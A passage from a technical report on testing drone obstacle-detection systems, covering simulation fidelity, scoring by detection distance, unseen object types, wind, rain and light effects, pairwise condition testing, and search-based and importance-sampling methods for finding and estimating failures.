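| Other aircraft below the horizon | 5,466 of 6,000 | 4 of 6 |
| Additional head-on flights | Not simulated separately | 0 of 5 |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the simulation is reliable and slightly pessimistic. It did identify the right weakness. But six flights without an unsafe approach are compatible with a true rate of unsafe approaches as high as 39%, and a system with the simulated 91% rate below the horizon would get four or fewer out of six about one time in ten. Six flights are therefore too few to show how far the simulation is from reality. Errors in the simulation could also cancel out, for example if the simulated aircraft were too easy to detect and the simulated trees too cluttered.

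A more sensitive check would be to reproduce each real flight in the simulator, with the same flight path and sunlight, and compare the real and simulated distances at which the detector first reports the object. The 17 pairs of distances would give much more information than 17 "safe" or "unsafe" results.

Rendered cables need a separate check because a simple renderer sets each pixel's colour from a single point at its centre. A vertical cable a quarter of a pixel wide covers that point about one time in four and otherwise vanishes, while a slanting cable becomes a row of dashes. A real camera would record a faint, continuous line. Better renderers sample several points in each pixel, but the tester should still photograph a real cable at 40 metres, render the same view and compare the brightness across the cable in both images.

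Pasting an object into a photograph keeps the real background but can leave a hard edge or the wrong lighting, and the detector may respond to these flaws. To check for this, the tester can paste in a patch of plain background the same way and see whether the detector reports an obstacle. The tester can then paste in an object that also appears in real recordings and compare the miss rates. This comparison may be the best use for an operator's six recordings of kites. Six are too few to measure a miss rate or to train a detector well, but if the detector misses three of them after detecting nearly every pasted kite, the pasted kites are too easy to detect.

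Rendered pictures are also poor evidence when the developer trained the detector on similar ones, because the detector may have learned what rendered objects look like. Peterson and colleagues mention a public set of about 131,000 synthetic drone pictures, but consider transfer from synthetic to real pictures an unsolved problem.

### Scoring by the last useful moment

Published scores are often averages over frames, and these can rank detectors wrongly for avoidance. Suppose detector A reports the same nine out of ten obstacles in every frame and never reports the tenth. Detector B reports all ten, but each in only 60% of frames, starting well before the last moment at which the drone can still avoid them. A scores higher than B, 90% to 60%, even though a drone using A hits the tenth obstacle and a drone using B avoids all ten.

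Amazon's contest used a better rule, under which an encounter counted as detected if the system had tracked the aircraft for at least three seconds before it came within 300 metres, or from the start of the encounter if it first appeared closer than that. AIcrowd notes that the deadline should depend on the closing speed. At 70 metres per second, the fastest in the set, 300 metres leaves about four seconds, but at 20 metres per second it leaves 15. For obstacles, the tester should set each scenario's deadline from the closing speed and the time the drone needs to move aside.

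The false alarm rate also depends on how the tester counts false alarms. A second ranking in the same contest scored single frames and allowed 0.0005 false reports per frame, or 18 an hour at ten frames a second. That is 36 times the main ranking's limit of one false track every two hours, though many of the 18 reports could come from one object.

In the thrown-ball tests, averaging detection rates over all distances would penalise the system for missing a ball that was already too close to avoid. In good light, the radar detected the smallest ball in 96% of throws at three to five metres, but in only 50% within the last metre. Mandaokar and Rinner therefore compared the distance at which the dodge was triggered with the critical distance. When they replayed the 300 throws made in the light and the dark, the trigger came early enough in 283. When they used only every third radar frame, it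 came early enough in 183. The number fell from 90 to 36 out of 100 for the smallest ball, and from 193 to 147 out of 200 for the other two combined.

Results for each object and condition can differ widely even when the total looks good. This table gives the share of the original throws that triggered a dodge:

| Ball | Light | Dark | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 cm | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| About 20 cm | 92% | 92% | 87% |
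| About 30 cm | 92% | 88% | 97% |

The overall figure is 89%, but the smallest ball was thrown only 30 times in smoke, so the true failure rate in that condition could be as high as about 47%. An operator should ask for a similar table with a row for each obstacle type, showing the number of different objects, the number of encounters and the upper confidence bound.

The tester should also record late detections that did not lead to a collision. In 12 of the 59 flown avoidances, the trigger came inside the critical distance and the drone still avoided a collision. This is not surprising, because the formula assumes a direct hit and does not account for braking. But a report that counted only collisions would not show how often the drone had less margin than its designers intended.

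Many image benchmarks use another score, overlap, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box divided by the total area they cover. For a 16-pixel bird, an error of eight pixels to one side cuts the score from 1 to a third, and an error of 16 pixels cuts it to zero, the same as if the detector had reported nothing. With the 1,000-pixel camera, eight pixels at 40 metres are 32 centimetres, which hardly matters to a drone that moves aside by several metres. Kondo and colleagues replaced overlap with a score based on the distance between the centres of the boxes, which is more useful for small obstacles.

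Overlap is also the main limitation of an otherwise impressive experiment on thin obstacles. *Poster: Skyshield* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system unrelated to Gao and colleagues' model of the same name. It uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. A moving thread leaves two close, parallel traces, one from each edge, and a small neural network learns to detect them. The system was tested on a steel wire 0.86 millimetres thick and a kite string 0.33 millimetres thick. A lidar and a depth camera detected neither, and a 4K colour camera recorded only faint traces that the background easily hid. Skyshield reached an average pixel-level F1 score of 0.71, while two conventional line-finding methods scored 0.12 and 0.13.

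This is good evidence that an event camera can detect threads that other sensors can't, but it doesn't give a miss rate. The score of 0.71 may understate the system's value, because a drone can avoid a string after detecting only part of it. But if the string becomes detectable only two metres away, the score overstates that value. Zhang and colleagues give no detection distances, so the next test should be to fly towards the string at realistic speeds and record when the system first reports it.

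### Naming objects or sensing occupied space

Some detectors identify the type of object they find, while others, such as those based on stereo cameras, lidar or radar, only detect whether something is in the space ahead.

A detector can miss objects because it has to choose a name for them. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* tested models that search for whatever categories a user types in, using overhead pictures, some of them from satellites, that contained 86,558 objects in 80 categories. The best model detected 25% of the objects, with 2.2 false reports for each correct one. Another model, Grounding DINO, detected 218 objects when it had to choose among all 80 names, and 3,409 when it was given only the names of things in the picture, one at a time. Some of the errors would not matter to a drone, because the list separates working chimneys from idle ones and oil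 tankers from other cargo ships. The rates also don't apply to a forward-facing camera, since the pictures were taken from above. But a detector that has to name strange objects before reporting them could miss some in the same way.

Misclassifying an object can also be dangerous. *Detecting What Matters* warns that a detector may confidently assign an unfamiliar object to a familiar category. If the software uses the category to estimate distance, the distance will be wrong too. Hughes gives the example of Casia mistaking a Boeing 737 for a light aircraft and concluding that it was very close. Underestimating the distance is the safer error. But if a system mistook a one-metre kite 40 metres away for an aircraft ten metres across, it would estimate the distance as 400 metres.

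A system that senses occupied space should miss fewer strange objects than a detector that names objects, because it can treat anything that reflects the signal, or has enough texture for stereo, as an obstacle. But it can also treat rain, leaves, insects, steam and spray as obstacles. A detector that names objects would discard most of these because they match nothing on its list. The sensor itself can also create false obstacles. Mandaokar and Rinner's radar produced ghost detections from signals that had bounced off more than one surface. They also calculated that when the drone flies at five metres per second with a 45-degree tilt, fixed objects would appear to move at up to 1.5 metres per second unless the software fully corrected for the tilt.

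Engineers therefore add filters, but these can make the system miss obstacles again. Mandaokar and Rinner's software ignores anything moving over the ground at less than one metre per second, which removes fixed clutter and slow walkers. It never dodged when no ball was thrown, but it would also ignore every cable and crane, and a kite hanging still in a steady wind. The operator should therefore find out what each filter removes and test an obstacle just within the range it ignores, such as a plastic sheet drifting at 0.8 metres per second. Sensors that detect occupied space can also miss thin objects, as the lidar and depth camera both missed the wire in the Skyshield test.

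Suppose the invented operator can choose between two systems that perform equally well on known types. One names objects, misses 40% of obstacles of unseen types and gives 0.2 false alarms an hour. The other senses occupied space, misses 5% of those obstacles and gives one false alarm an hour. With 0.6 encounters a year with unseen types, the second system would prevent about 0.21 more collisions a year than the first, or about one every five years, but it would cause 40,000 more false alarms a year. If the drone swerved at every false alarm, the second system would be safer only if fewer than about one in 190,000 of these swerves ended in a collision.

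The choice looks better if the drone responds more gently to objects it can't classify, for example by slowing down until it has a clearer view. An operator could then use both kinds of detector and have the drone swerve immediately only when they agree or when the obstacle is close. In any case, the operator should compare the systems at the same false-alarm rate.

### Objects the model has never met

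The 1.2% of encounters that involve unseen types need their own test. The usual method keeps whole types of object out of training, so that every picture of a kite, for example, appears only in the test. The developer must also keep kites out of the validation set, because a confidence cut-off chosen using kites would be partly fitted to them. Training on paragliders makes a test on kites easier, so the developer should report the most similar type that remained in the training data.

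This method works less well for models pretrained on very large collections of internet images. One of the models in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* was trained on ten billion image-text pairs. Its training data almost certainly included kites, and nobody can search a collection that size for every unusual object. Testers can instead build objects that have no ordinary counterpart, such as irregular foam shapes with mixed colours and surfaces, and tow or suspend them like any other obstacle. The objects should vary in size, thickness and reflectivity, because 59 foam blocks that differ only in colour would be much closer to one type of object than to 59.

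The miss rate on foam shapes can't simply be used as the rate on unseen types, because the shapes are not a random sample of what the drone will meet. But if the detector misses 20% of the shapes and only 2% of the kites kept out of training, the kites probably resembled the training data more than the developer thought, and 20% is the safer figure to use when dividing up the permitted misses. Unseen types make up 1.2% of encounters, so a 20% miss rate on them would alone cause 2.4 misses per 1,000 encounters, more than twice what the operator's target allows.

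## Testing in gusts, rain and poor light

Wind affects obstacle detection as well as flight control, so checking that the drone keeps to its path is not enough. A detector that picks out a kite on a calm, bright day may miss it in a gust because wind changes what the camera records. The drone may also need more warning, which means detecting the kite from much farther away. Some hazards depend on wind, since people fly kites in it and it blows plastic sheets off building sites. Gusts therefore probably account for a larger share of hazard encounters than of flight hours.

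### What a gust does to the picture

A gust tips and shakes a small drone, and a camera fixed to the frame turns with it. With the 1,000-pixel camera from the cable example, a one-degree turn shifts the picture by about 17 pixels. If the drone rotates at 50 degrees per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, each point smears across about nine pixels. Without blur, the one-centimetre cable at 40 metres darkened a line of pixels by about a quarter against a white sky. If the picture moves across the cable, that darkening spreads over a band nine pixels wide and falls to about 3%. Movement along the cable leaves it almost as clear as before, so a sudden pitch could hide a horizontal cable but leave a vertical mast visible.

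Poor light worsens the smear because the camera needs a longer exposure. At 40 milliseconds the smear would be 35 pixels long, and the cable would darken each pixel by less than 1%. A large tilt can also move the obstacle out of the frame. If the picture is 1,000 pixels high, the camera covers about 27 degrees above and below its centre, so a 30-degree tilt would put an obstacle straight ahead out of view.

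Wind also moves the obstacle and its background. *Motion Blur Robust Wheat Pest Damage Detection with Dynamic Fuzzy Feature Fusion* (2026) reports that wind causes 5 to 15 pixels of blur in pictures of crop leaves. In *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots* (Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues, 2026), air from the propellers made a sheet of clear film flutter. The film's estimated position kept changing, so the software could switch rapidly between dodging left and right. Making the software slower to change direction helped.

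Blur can make a learned detector much less accurate. In *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (2026), a detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, was 21.5% on blurry drone footage and 33.8% after one of the tested sharpening programs processed it. But sharpening takes time, and at a closing speed of 30 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second reduces the warning distance by three metres.

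### How far away the drone must detect an obstacle

The earlier formula for critical distance also gives the detection distance a drone needs in wind. Without the safety radius, which would add a little more, it is the closing speed multiplied by the total of the delay and the time to move aside. That last time depends on how hard the drone can accelerate sideways:

time to move aside = √(2 × sidestep ÷ sideways acceleration)

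Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, takes 0.5 seconds to detect an obstacle and decide what to do, and has to move five metres aside, accelerating at 5 m/s². The sidestep takes about 1.41 seconds, so the drone needs 1.91 seconds in total and must detect the obstacle about 38 metres away. A gust can raise the closing speed, use up some of the thrust needed for the sidestep, or both.

| Conditions | Closing speed | Time needed | Required distance |
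|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 20 m/s | 1.91 s | 38 m |
| Half the acceleration available | 20 m/s | 2.5 s | 50 m |
| Tailwind of 10 m/s | 30 m/s | 1.91 s | 57 m |
| Tailwind and half the acceleration | 30 m/s | 2.5 s | 75 m |

A detector that is reliable out to 50 metres has 12 metres to spare in calm air but is 25 metres short in the worst gust, even if the gust doesn't affect the picture. If blur also cuts its range to 40 metres, it is 35 metres short.

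The tailwind rows assume that the drone keeps a constant airspeed. A tailwind would only briefly speed up a drone that holds its ground speed, because the drone would reduce its airspeed to compensate. A headwind may be worse for that drone, because a plastic sheet blowing towards it at 10 metres per second also produces a closing speed of 30 metres per second. The tester therefore needs to know which speed the autopilot holds before choosing the wind direction for each obstacle.

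If the sideways force of the wind grows with the square of its speed, a crosswind that uses half of a drone's available acceleration has to be only about 40% faster to use all of it. The drone then can't move aside against the wind, however early it detects the obstacle. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) reports a run in which acceleration was limited to 0.5 m/s², too little to dodge obstacles. The avoidance software had no safe command available at 352 sampled moments, and the minimum clearance fell to −1.4 metres. The drone also followed its planned path more closely than it did with enough acceleration to dodge, so a tester who scored only path-keeping would have rated the unsafe run higher.

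*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) adds another delay to the calculation, because a quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. If tilting takes 0.2 seconds, the distance in the last row of the table rises from 75 to 81 metres.

Velmurugan and colleagues' flights show the effect of speed alone. Their palm-sized drone, which detects obstacles by ultrasound, flew through the same indoor layout at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres per second and succeeded in 100%, 82% and 73% of flights. They flew each course only 20 times or slightly more, so the difference between the two higher speeds could be chance, but the formula does predict that success falls as speed rises. The sensor's range was about 1.7 metres, which gives 0.8 seconds of warning at the top speed. It detected thin obstacles only within 40 centimetres, which would give 0.2 seconds.

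In some outdoor flights, the drone dodged a tree, but the wind then pushed it back into the tree. A test should therefore continue until the drone is well past the obstacle.

Even infrequent gusts can push the invented operator over its collision target. If one encounter in 100 took place in a gust that the drone couldn't handle, gusts alone would cause ten collisions per 1,000 encounters, ten times the target.

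### Fan walls, gust models and real wind

A conventional wind tunnel creates turbulence with fixed grids and blocks. According to *Turbulence enhancement of a fan array wind generator using geometric texturing* (2025), such tunnels can't switch quickly between types of flow or produce the extreme, changing turbulence that drone tests need. A fan wall can do both because it has many small fans with separately controlled speeds. Folk (2026), in *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, describes a fan wall at NASA's Ames Research Center that has 1,134 fans, measures nine feet by six (2.7 by 1.8 metres) and produces winds of up to 16 metres per second.

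Folk flew a very small drone among model buildings in front of this wall. The experiments tested control and route planning in real moving air, but a separate computer simulated the drone's lidar, so they did not test how wind affects the sensor. Space is also limited. Even a larger wall of 40 by 40 fans, described in *Performance Evaluation of a Fan-Array Wind Tunnel for Advanced Aerodynamic Studies* (2025), has a test section only 3.25 metres square, which is too small for a 75-metre approach.

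A fan wall can still help test detection. The team can hover the real drone in its gusts and record how fast the camera turns and how long each exposure lasts. It can then put the same camera on a motorised mount outdoors, point it at a cable or crane 50 metres away, and reproduce the recorded motion.

Simulation has no such limit on space. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) describes wind models of increasing complexity, starting with no wind and then a single gust of a standard shape:

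gust speed = ½ × peak speed × (1 − cos(2π × distance into the gust ÷ gust length))

The wind rises smoothly to its peak halfway through the gust, then falls back to zero. For a quadrotor, the recommended gust length is roughly one to ten rotor diameters, because the aircraft responds most strongly to gusts of that size. With rotors half a metre across, the longest gust would be five metres, and a drone flying at an airspeed of 20 metres per second would cross it in a quarter of a second. That is enough time to shake the camera, but the gust would end well before a 2.5-second avoidance was complete. To reproduce the last row of the distance table, the tester also needs gusts at least 50 metres long.

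The next step is random turbulence, which the Dryden model produces by filtering random noise so that slow and fast fluctuations occur in realistic proportions. In *Spatio-Temporal Wind Modeling for UAV Simulations* (2019), the model agreed well with measurements from a small drone on a "moderately gusty" day. But *Quad-rotor Flight Simulation in Realistic Atmospheric Conditions* (2019) lists the model's inputs as the drone's altitude, velocity and orientation, with nothing about buildings. At the same height and wind setting, the model therefore gives much the same turbulence over a field as behind a tower block. A Dryden test can also be very mild, as in *Onboard Wind Estimation for Small UAVs Equipped with Low-Cost Sensors* (2026), where the disturbances never exceeded 1 metre per second. An operator should therefore ask for the peak gust speed and how long the gusts lasted.

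Simulating wind around buildings requires a model of the buildings. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), another FAA-sponsored study, simulated airflow in parts of New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and Dallas. It found eddies at building corners, abrupt changes in wind over short distances, and streets that funnel and speed up the wind. ASSURE advises operators to fly smooth arcs around corners instead of right-angle turns. Corners also make detection harder, because a building can hide a crane until the drone is much closer than 75 metres.

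ASSURE's planned future work includes checking these simulations with flights of instrumented drones. An operator can start small by placing an obstacle near a building corner, with wind sensors beside the obstacle and on the roof, and recording the wind, tilt, exposure and detection distance on every pass. The operator will spend most of the time waiting for wind. If one pass in 20 meets a strong enough gust, it takes about 1,180 passes to collect the 59 gust passes without a miss that would rule out a miss rate above 5%.

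### Rain, fog and darkness

Testers can add weather to existing pictures without changing the object, background or label, so any change in detection comes from the weather. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) did this with drone pictures of people on the ground. One detector found 89% of the people in the original pictures. With the most severe effects, it found 86% in rain, 48% with motion blur, and none in low light. The low-light setting kept about 4.5% of the original light, which corresponds to dim dusk. Glare raised another detector's false reports from 33 to 655.

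The rain and blur results depended heavily on the pictures. On a second set, with larger pictures taken from higher up, the same type of detector found 6% of people in rain and fewer than 1% with blur. The software had scaled the blur to the picture size, making it 100 pixels long instead of 16, although most people were about the same size in pixels in both sets. Testers should therefore report both the blur length and the object size. The shape of the blur matters too. Vinaykumar and Kamasani smeared each picture in one straight direction, whereas real drone blur combines movement and rotation and varies across the frame, as *Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery* (2026) points out.

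Better detection in artificial weather or darkness may not carry over to real conditions. After further training on moderately darkened pictures, Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detector found 19% of people at the darkest artificial setting, up from none. In 300 real night pictures, it found 4 of 759 people, up from 2. The real pictures showed city streets, which the training pictures did not, so darkness may not be the only reason for the poor result.

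Two studies found sharp drops in detection accuracy at different levels of fog. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* used ten levels of artificial fog. On a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy of a detector trained on clear pictures fell from 0.57 to 0.37 at the lightest level and to 0.12 at the fourth. In ASSURE's simulated scenes, the same measure was 0.91 in clear air, 0.87 in light fog, 0.83 in moderate fog and 0.41 in heavy fog. The results may differ partly because "light" fog means something different in each study. Automatic image-quality scores would not have resolved the difference, because both of the scores that ASSURE tried were better for pictures with light fog than for clear ones, although the detector was less accurate in light fog.

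Visibility in metres would be a more useful label. By a common definition, it is the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains:

remaining contrast = e^(−3 × distance ÷ visibility)

If visibility is 300 metres, an obstacle keeps about 68% of its contrast at 38 metres but only 47% at 75 metres. Poor visibility therefore does more harm in a gust, because the drone has to detect the obstacle from farther away.

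Testers can also measure the weather's effect on detection distance directly, because a drone can lose range without its success rate falling. The radar that Mandaokar and Rinner tested triggered a dodge for the largest ball slightly more often in smoke than in good light, but the average trigger distance fell by about 20%, from 3.7 to 3.0 metres.

In flight tests, differences between obstacle courses can hide the effect of weather. Velmurugan and colleagues' drone succeeded in 90% of flights in dense artificial fog but only about 70% on another indoor course with no added weather and a different mix of obstacles. To measure the fog's effect, a team has to fly the same course with and without it. The same group compared sensors on objects one metre away. In fog, the lidar performed worse and the depth camera failed. Radar worked in fog, snow and darkness but could not detect thin plastic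 film. The sensors could well rank differently at 50 metres.

Adding rain streaks to an image leaves out the drops that land on a real lens. Rain can also affect other sensors, as it did before two Amazon drones crashed at Pendleton, Oregon. An operator that intends to fly in rain therefore needs some test flights in real rain.

### Testing conditions together

Vinaykumar and Kamasani applied one condition at a time, but a storm can bring wind, rain and poor light together. Five factors, such as wind, light, rain, obstacle and direction of approach, with four values each, give 1,024 combinations. A pairwise design reduces the number by including every pair of values in at least one test. For those five factors, 16 tests are enough. The method is easier to follow with three factors of two values each, where four tests cover every pair:

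| Test | Wind | Sun | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | High | Wide |
| 2 | Calm | Low, ahead | Thin |
| 3 | Gust | High | Thin |
| 4 | Gust | Low, ahead | Wide |

No test combines a thin obstacle, a gust and low sun. The 16-test design also leaves out three-quarters of the three-way combinations. Covering every combination takes 64 tests.

The case for pairwise testing comes mostly from conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) describe a study of 109 medical-device failures in which testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of the flaws. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. But NIST, the US national standards laboratory, warns in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that testing pairs is not enough, and recommends testing combinations of four to six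 factors for strong assurance. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a fatal car crash that involved a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle.

Learned detectors may be harder to cover with tests than ordinary software, because several moderate losses can add up to a failure that no single condition causes. Suppose a detector has a range of 130 metres in good conditions, and a gust, low sun and a thin obstacle each cut it by 20%. Any two together leave 83 metres, which is still more than the 75 metres required in a gust. All three leave 67 metres, and the drone hits the obstacle. The detector would pass all four tests in the table, because none of them combines all three conditions. A tester who recorded distances as well as passes would see only eight metres to spare in tests 3 and 4 and know to try the missing combination.

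In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much a reduced set of tests can miss. They tested four models that answer questions about pictures, using every combination of picture damage and misspelling in a fixed library. For three of the models, more than a quarter of the questions that had passed every single-condition test failed under some combination. Two of those three were versions of a model called Qwen. For these two, pairwise designs with 25 tests found 53% to 57% of such questions on average. Starting with the harshest combinations found 65% to 68%, and an order based on other models' failures found about 80%. The percentages won't transfer to drone obstacles, which are a different problem, but the order of testing is worth copying. Milder combinations can also cause failures that the harshest ones miss. Among questions on which the Qwen models passed every single-condition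 test and the 25 harshest combinations, 11% to 14% failed under a milder combination.

An operator could run the 64-test design in simulation, then fly the combinations with the smallest margins, including any that caused problems for earlier detectors. An automated search could look for worse values between the chosen settings. The tester should exclude combinations that hardly ever occur, such as thick fog in a strong wind, before generating the design, because deleting a test afterwards also removes the other pairs it contained.

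One pass in each combination can reveal a weakness but is too little to establish a miss rate. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% in each of the 64 combinations would take 3,776 encounters in total without a miss, more than the 2,995 needed for the operator's overall target.

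## Searching simulated scenarios for failures

In simulation, a tester can run thousands of encounters without risking a drone, including combinations of gust, light and obstacle that might take years to come up in real flights. Testers can use these runs to find failures, so that the developer can fix them or the operator can avoid the conditions that cause them, or to estimate how often failures would happen in service. A tester looking for failures chooses harsh scenarios, so the share of those runs that end in a collision is not a reliable estimate of the collision rate in service. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also distinguishes finding any failure from finding the most likely one, and notes that acceptance and certification need an estimate of the failure probability.

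### How a search works

Suppose a tester wants to know when a drone would hit a plastic sheet drifting across its route. A simple search repeats four steps:

1. Choose values for the scenario, such as the sheet's speed and the height of the sun.
2. Simulate the flight.
3. Score the run by the drone's nearest approach to the sheet.
4. Change one value, simulate again, and keep the change if the drone came closer.

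In the first run, the sheet drifts at 5 metres per second and the drone clears it by six metres. At 7 metres per second the clearance falls to four metres, so the search keeps the faster sheet. A higher sun raises the clearance to five metres, so the search drops that change and tries a lower sun, which reduces the clearance to two metres. A few more steps may produce a collision. If the tester recorded only whether the drone hit the sheet, all these runs would count as passes, and the tester could not tell which changes reduced the clearance.

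The distance at which a learned detector first reports an obstacle, minus the distance the drone needs to avoid it, is often a better score than how close the drone comes to the obstacle. A drone can pass close to an obstacle simply because its route planner took it through a narrow gap.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that searches like this tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. Restarting the search from different values helps, as does rejecting failures that closely resemble earlier ones.

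Very small changes to a scenario can also change the outcome. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) shows four simulated flights between two boxes, with one box in a slightly different place each time. The drone flew through smoothly in the first, hesitated but kept a safe distance in the second, came too close in the third and crashed in the fourth. Even an identical test can pass in one run and fail in the next, because the sensors, the avoidance software and the simulator all involve some randomness. A scenario that causes a crash in one run out of five has about a 51% chance of passing three runs in a row, so testers should repeat close calls more than three times.

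### The UAV Testing Competition

Since 2024, software researchers have compared search programs in the UAV Testing Competition. The programs test PX4-Avoidance, an add-on to the open-source autopilot PX4. The autopilot plans the next points on the route, and PX4-Avoidance uses a forward-facing stereo camera to detect obstacles and moves the points if they lead too close to one.

Each competing program, called a generator, receives a fixed flight plan and tries to make the drone fly unsafely by placing boxes in its way. The rules in Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024), *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, allow up to four boxes, which must stand on the ground, rise above the drone's flight height and leave it a possible route. A run earns five points if the drone comes within 0.25 metres of a box, two points if it comes within one metre, one point if it comes within 1.5 metres, and otherwise none.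 The organisers repeat each test, average the points, and favour short flights with few boxes:

test score = 10 × average points ÷ (number of boxes² × average flight time in minutes)

A two-box test that brings the drone within 0.25 metres of a box on every run of a five-minute flight scores 2.5, and the same result with four boxes would score about 0.6. In the competition's first edition, WOGAN-UAV won with 53.69 points, just ahead of TUMB with 52.00. Every generator found unsafe flights in at least three of the six flight plans.

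The organisers have since given more credit for variety. In 2026, unsafe flights counted for half of the ranking, variety in the boxes for a quarter and variety in the flight paths for a quarter. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) recalculated the results for three flight plans and added their own generator, which uses a neural network to screen tests.

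| Generator | Unsafe tests among those evaluated | Rank for varied flight paths, by flight plan | Overall 2026 score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 2, 2, 3 | 5.50 |
| Neural-network screening | 58 of 60 | 3, 4, 4 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 1, 1, 1 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 4, 3, 2 | 9.75 |

Screening saves time because a full simulation can last several minutes. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes an earlier generator by two of the same researchers, which screened tests with a simple simulation of the drone's path. The generator needed only two boxes, one blocking the route and the other close by at a right angle to the first, so the drone has to fly an S-shaped path between them.

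Shrinah and colleagues replaced the simple simulation with a small neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to two boxes from their sizes and positions. To train and check the network, they simulated 2,716 random tests, of which 265 (about 10%) were unsafe, meaning the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box. When they used the network to choose tests, 375 of 900 (about 42%) were unsafe. Including the simulations used to train and check the network, the method found 640 unsafe tests in 3,616 simulations, about 1.8 times the 350 or so that random testing alone would have found. This advantage grows as testers reuse the network.

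The network's typical error was 0.5 metres on tests like those in its training data, but 0.7 to 1.5 metres on the competition's flight plans. Errors that large are tolerable for screening, because the full simulator checks every test the network selects. But the simulator never checks a dangerous test that the network wrongly rates as safe.

The network's tests also had the most varied boxes on all three flight plans, but the resulting flight paths were among the least varied. Fifty different arrangements of boxes may therefore all reveal the same weakness.

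### From boxes to birds and plastic sheets

The competition is a good test of search methods but a poor test of the hazards on an operator's list. The 2025 page of the UAV Testing Competition describes the obstacles as static, and the 2026 call from ICST, one of the two software-testing events that host it, mentions changing only their sizes and positions. The boxes must stand on the ground and rise above the flight height, so they can't represent a cable above a climbing drone or a crane whose top is level with the route. PX4-Avoidance also follows hand-written rules, so its failures are weak evidence of what a learned detector would miss.

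Simulators can include moving obstacles. *SPOT* (2026) describes tests of a route planner among moving cylinders and with people walking and running in Gazebo, the simulator that the competition uses. The cylinders moved at no more than half a metre per second, and the planner received their exact positions, so only the tests with people required detection. A diving bird moves many times faster than the cylinders did, and a plastic sheet changes shape as it drifts. The four-step search works for both once someone has modelled how they move and look, which takes most of the effort.

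### Finding the likeliest failure

A search without limits can nearly always cause a collision, for example with a gust far stronger than any on record. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to reach a failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. At each step of the simulation, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a turn by another aircraft. Its total reward is:

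- the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' likelihoods,
- plus a bonus if the run ends in a failure,
- minus the miss distance if it doesn't.

The miss distance guides the program towards a failure. Once it has found one, it can earn more only by finding a likelier failure.

Suppose the gust in each second follows a standard normal distribution, independently of the others. The logarithm of a gust's likelihood is then minus half the square of its strength, plus a constant. Three gusts in a row of strength 2 contribute −6, while one gust of strength 4 and two calm seconds contribute −8. If either sequence would push the drone into a mast, the program ranks the three moderate gusts higher because they are about seven times as likely. A tester who considered only single strong gusts might never try them.

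Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for crewed aircraft, while the FAA was developing it. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the alert, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. They also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Some happened because all three aircraft received instructions from the system to climb at the same rate, a weakness the developers already knew about.

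Finding near collisions in 18 of 100 searches doesn't give a failure rate, because the researchers started from dangerous positions and the program chose the pilots' manoeuvres. When other researchers simulated nearly six million encounters without such a search, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1.7 per 10,000, roughly a thousand times less often. The other 82 encounters weren't necessarily safe, since Lee and colleagues point out that a near collision may have been impossible or the search may have failed to find one.

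Fixing the most likely failure first is sensible, but that failure may account for little of the total risk. If one sequence of gusts that causes a failure has a probability of one in a million, and a thousand others each have a probability of one in ten million, the others together are a hundred times as likely.

### Estimating the failure rate with importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs a model of how often each condition occurs, such as one of the gust models used for flight simulation. Suppose gust strength follows a standard normal distribution and the simulated drone hits a mast whenever the value exceeds 3.72. The probability of a collision is then about one in 10,000.

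With plain sampling, the tester draws gusts from this distribution and counts collisions. If each run has probability p of a collision, n runs produce about np collisions, and the count varies by chance by about √(np), so the relative error is about 1 ÷ √(np). Reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 collisions, which takes about a million runs if p is one in 10,000.

Importance sampling draws the gusts from a different distribution that makes failures common, then corrects for the change. Here the tester can use a normal distribution centred on 3.72, so that about half the runs end in a collision. Each collision then counts only by its weight, which is how likely that gust is in service divided by how likely it is in the test:

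weight = e^(−x²/2) ÷ e^(−(x − 3.72)²/2) = e^(3.72²/2 − 3.72x)

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed runs ÷ number of runs

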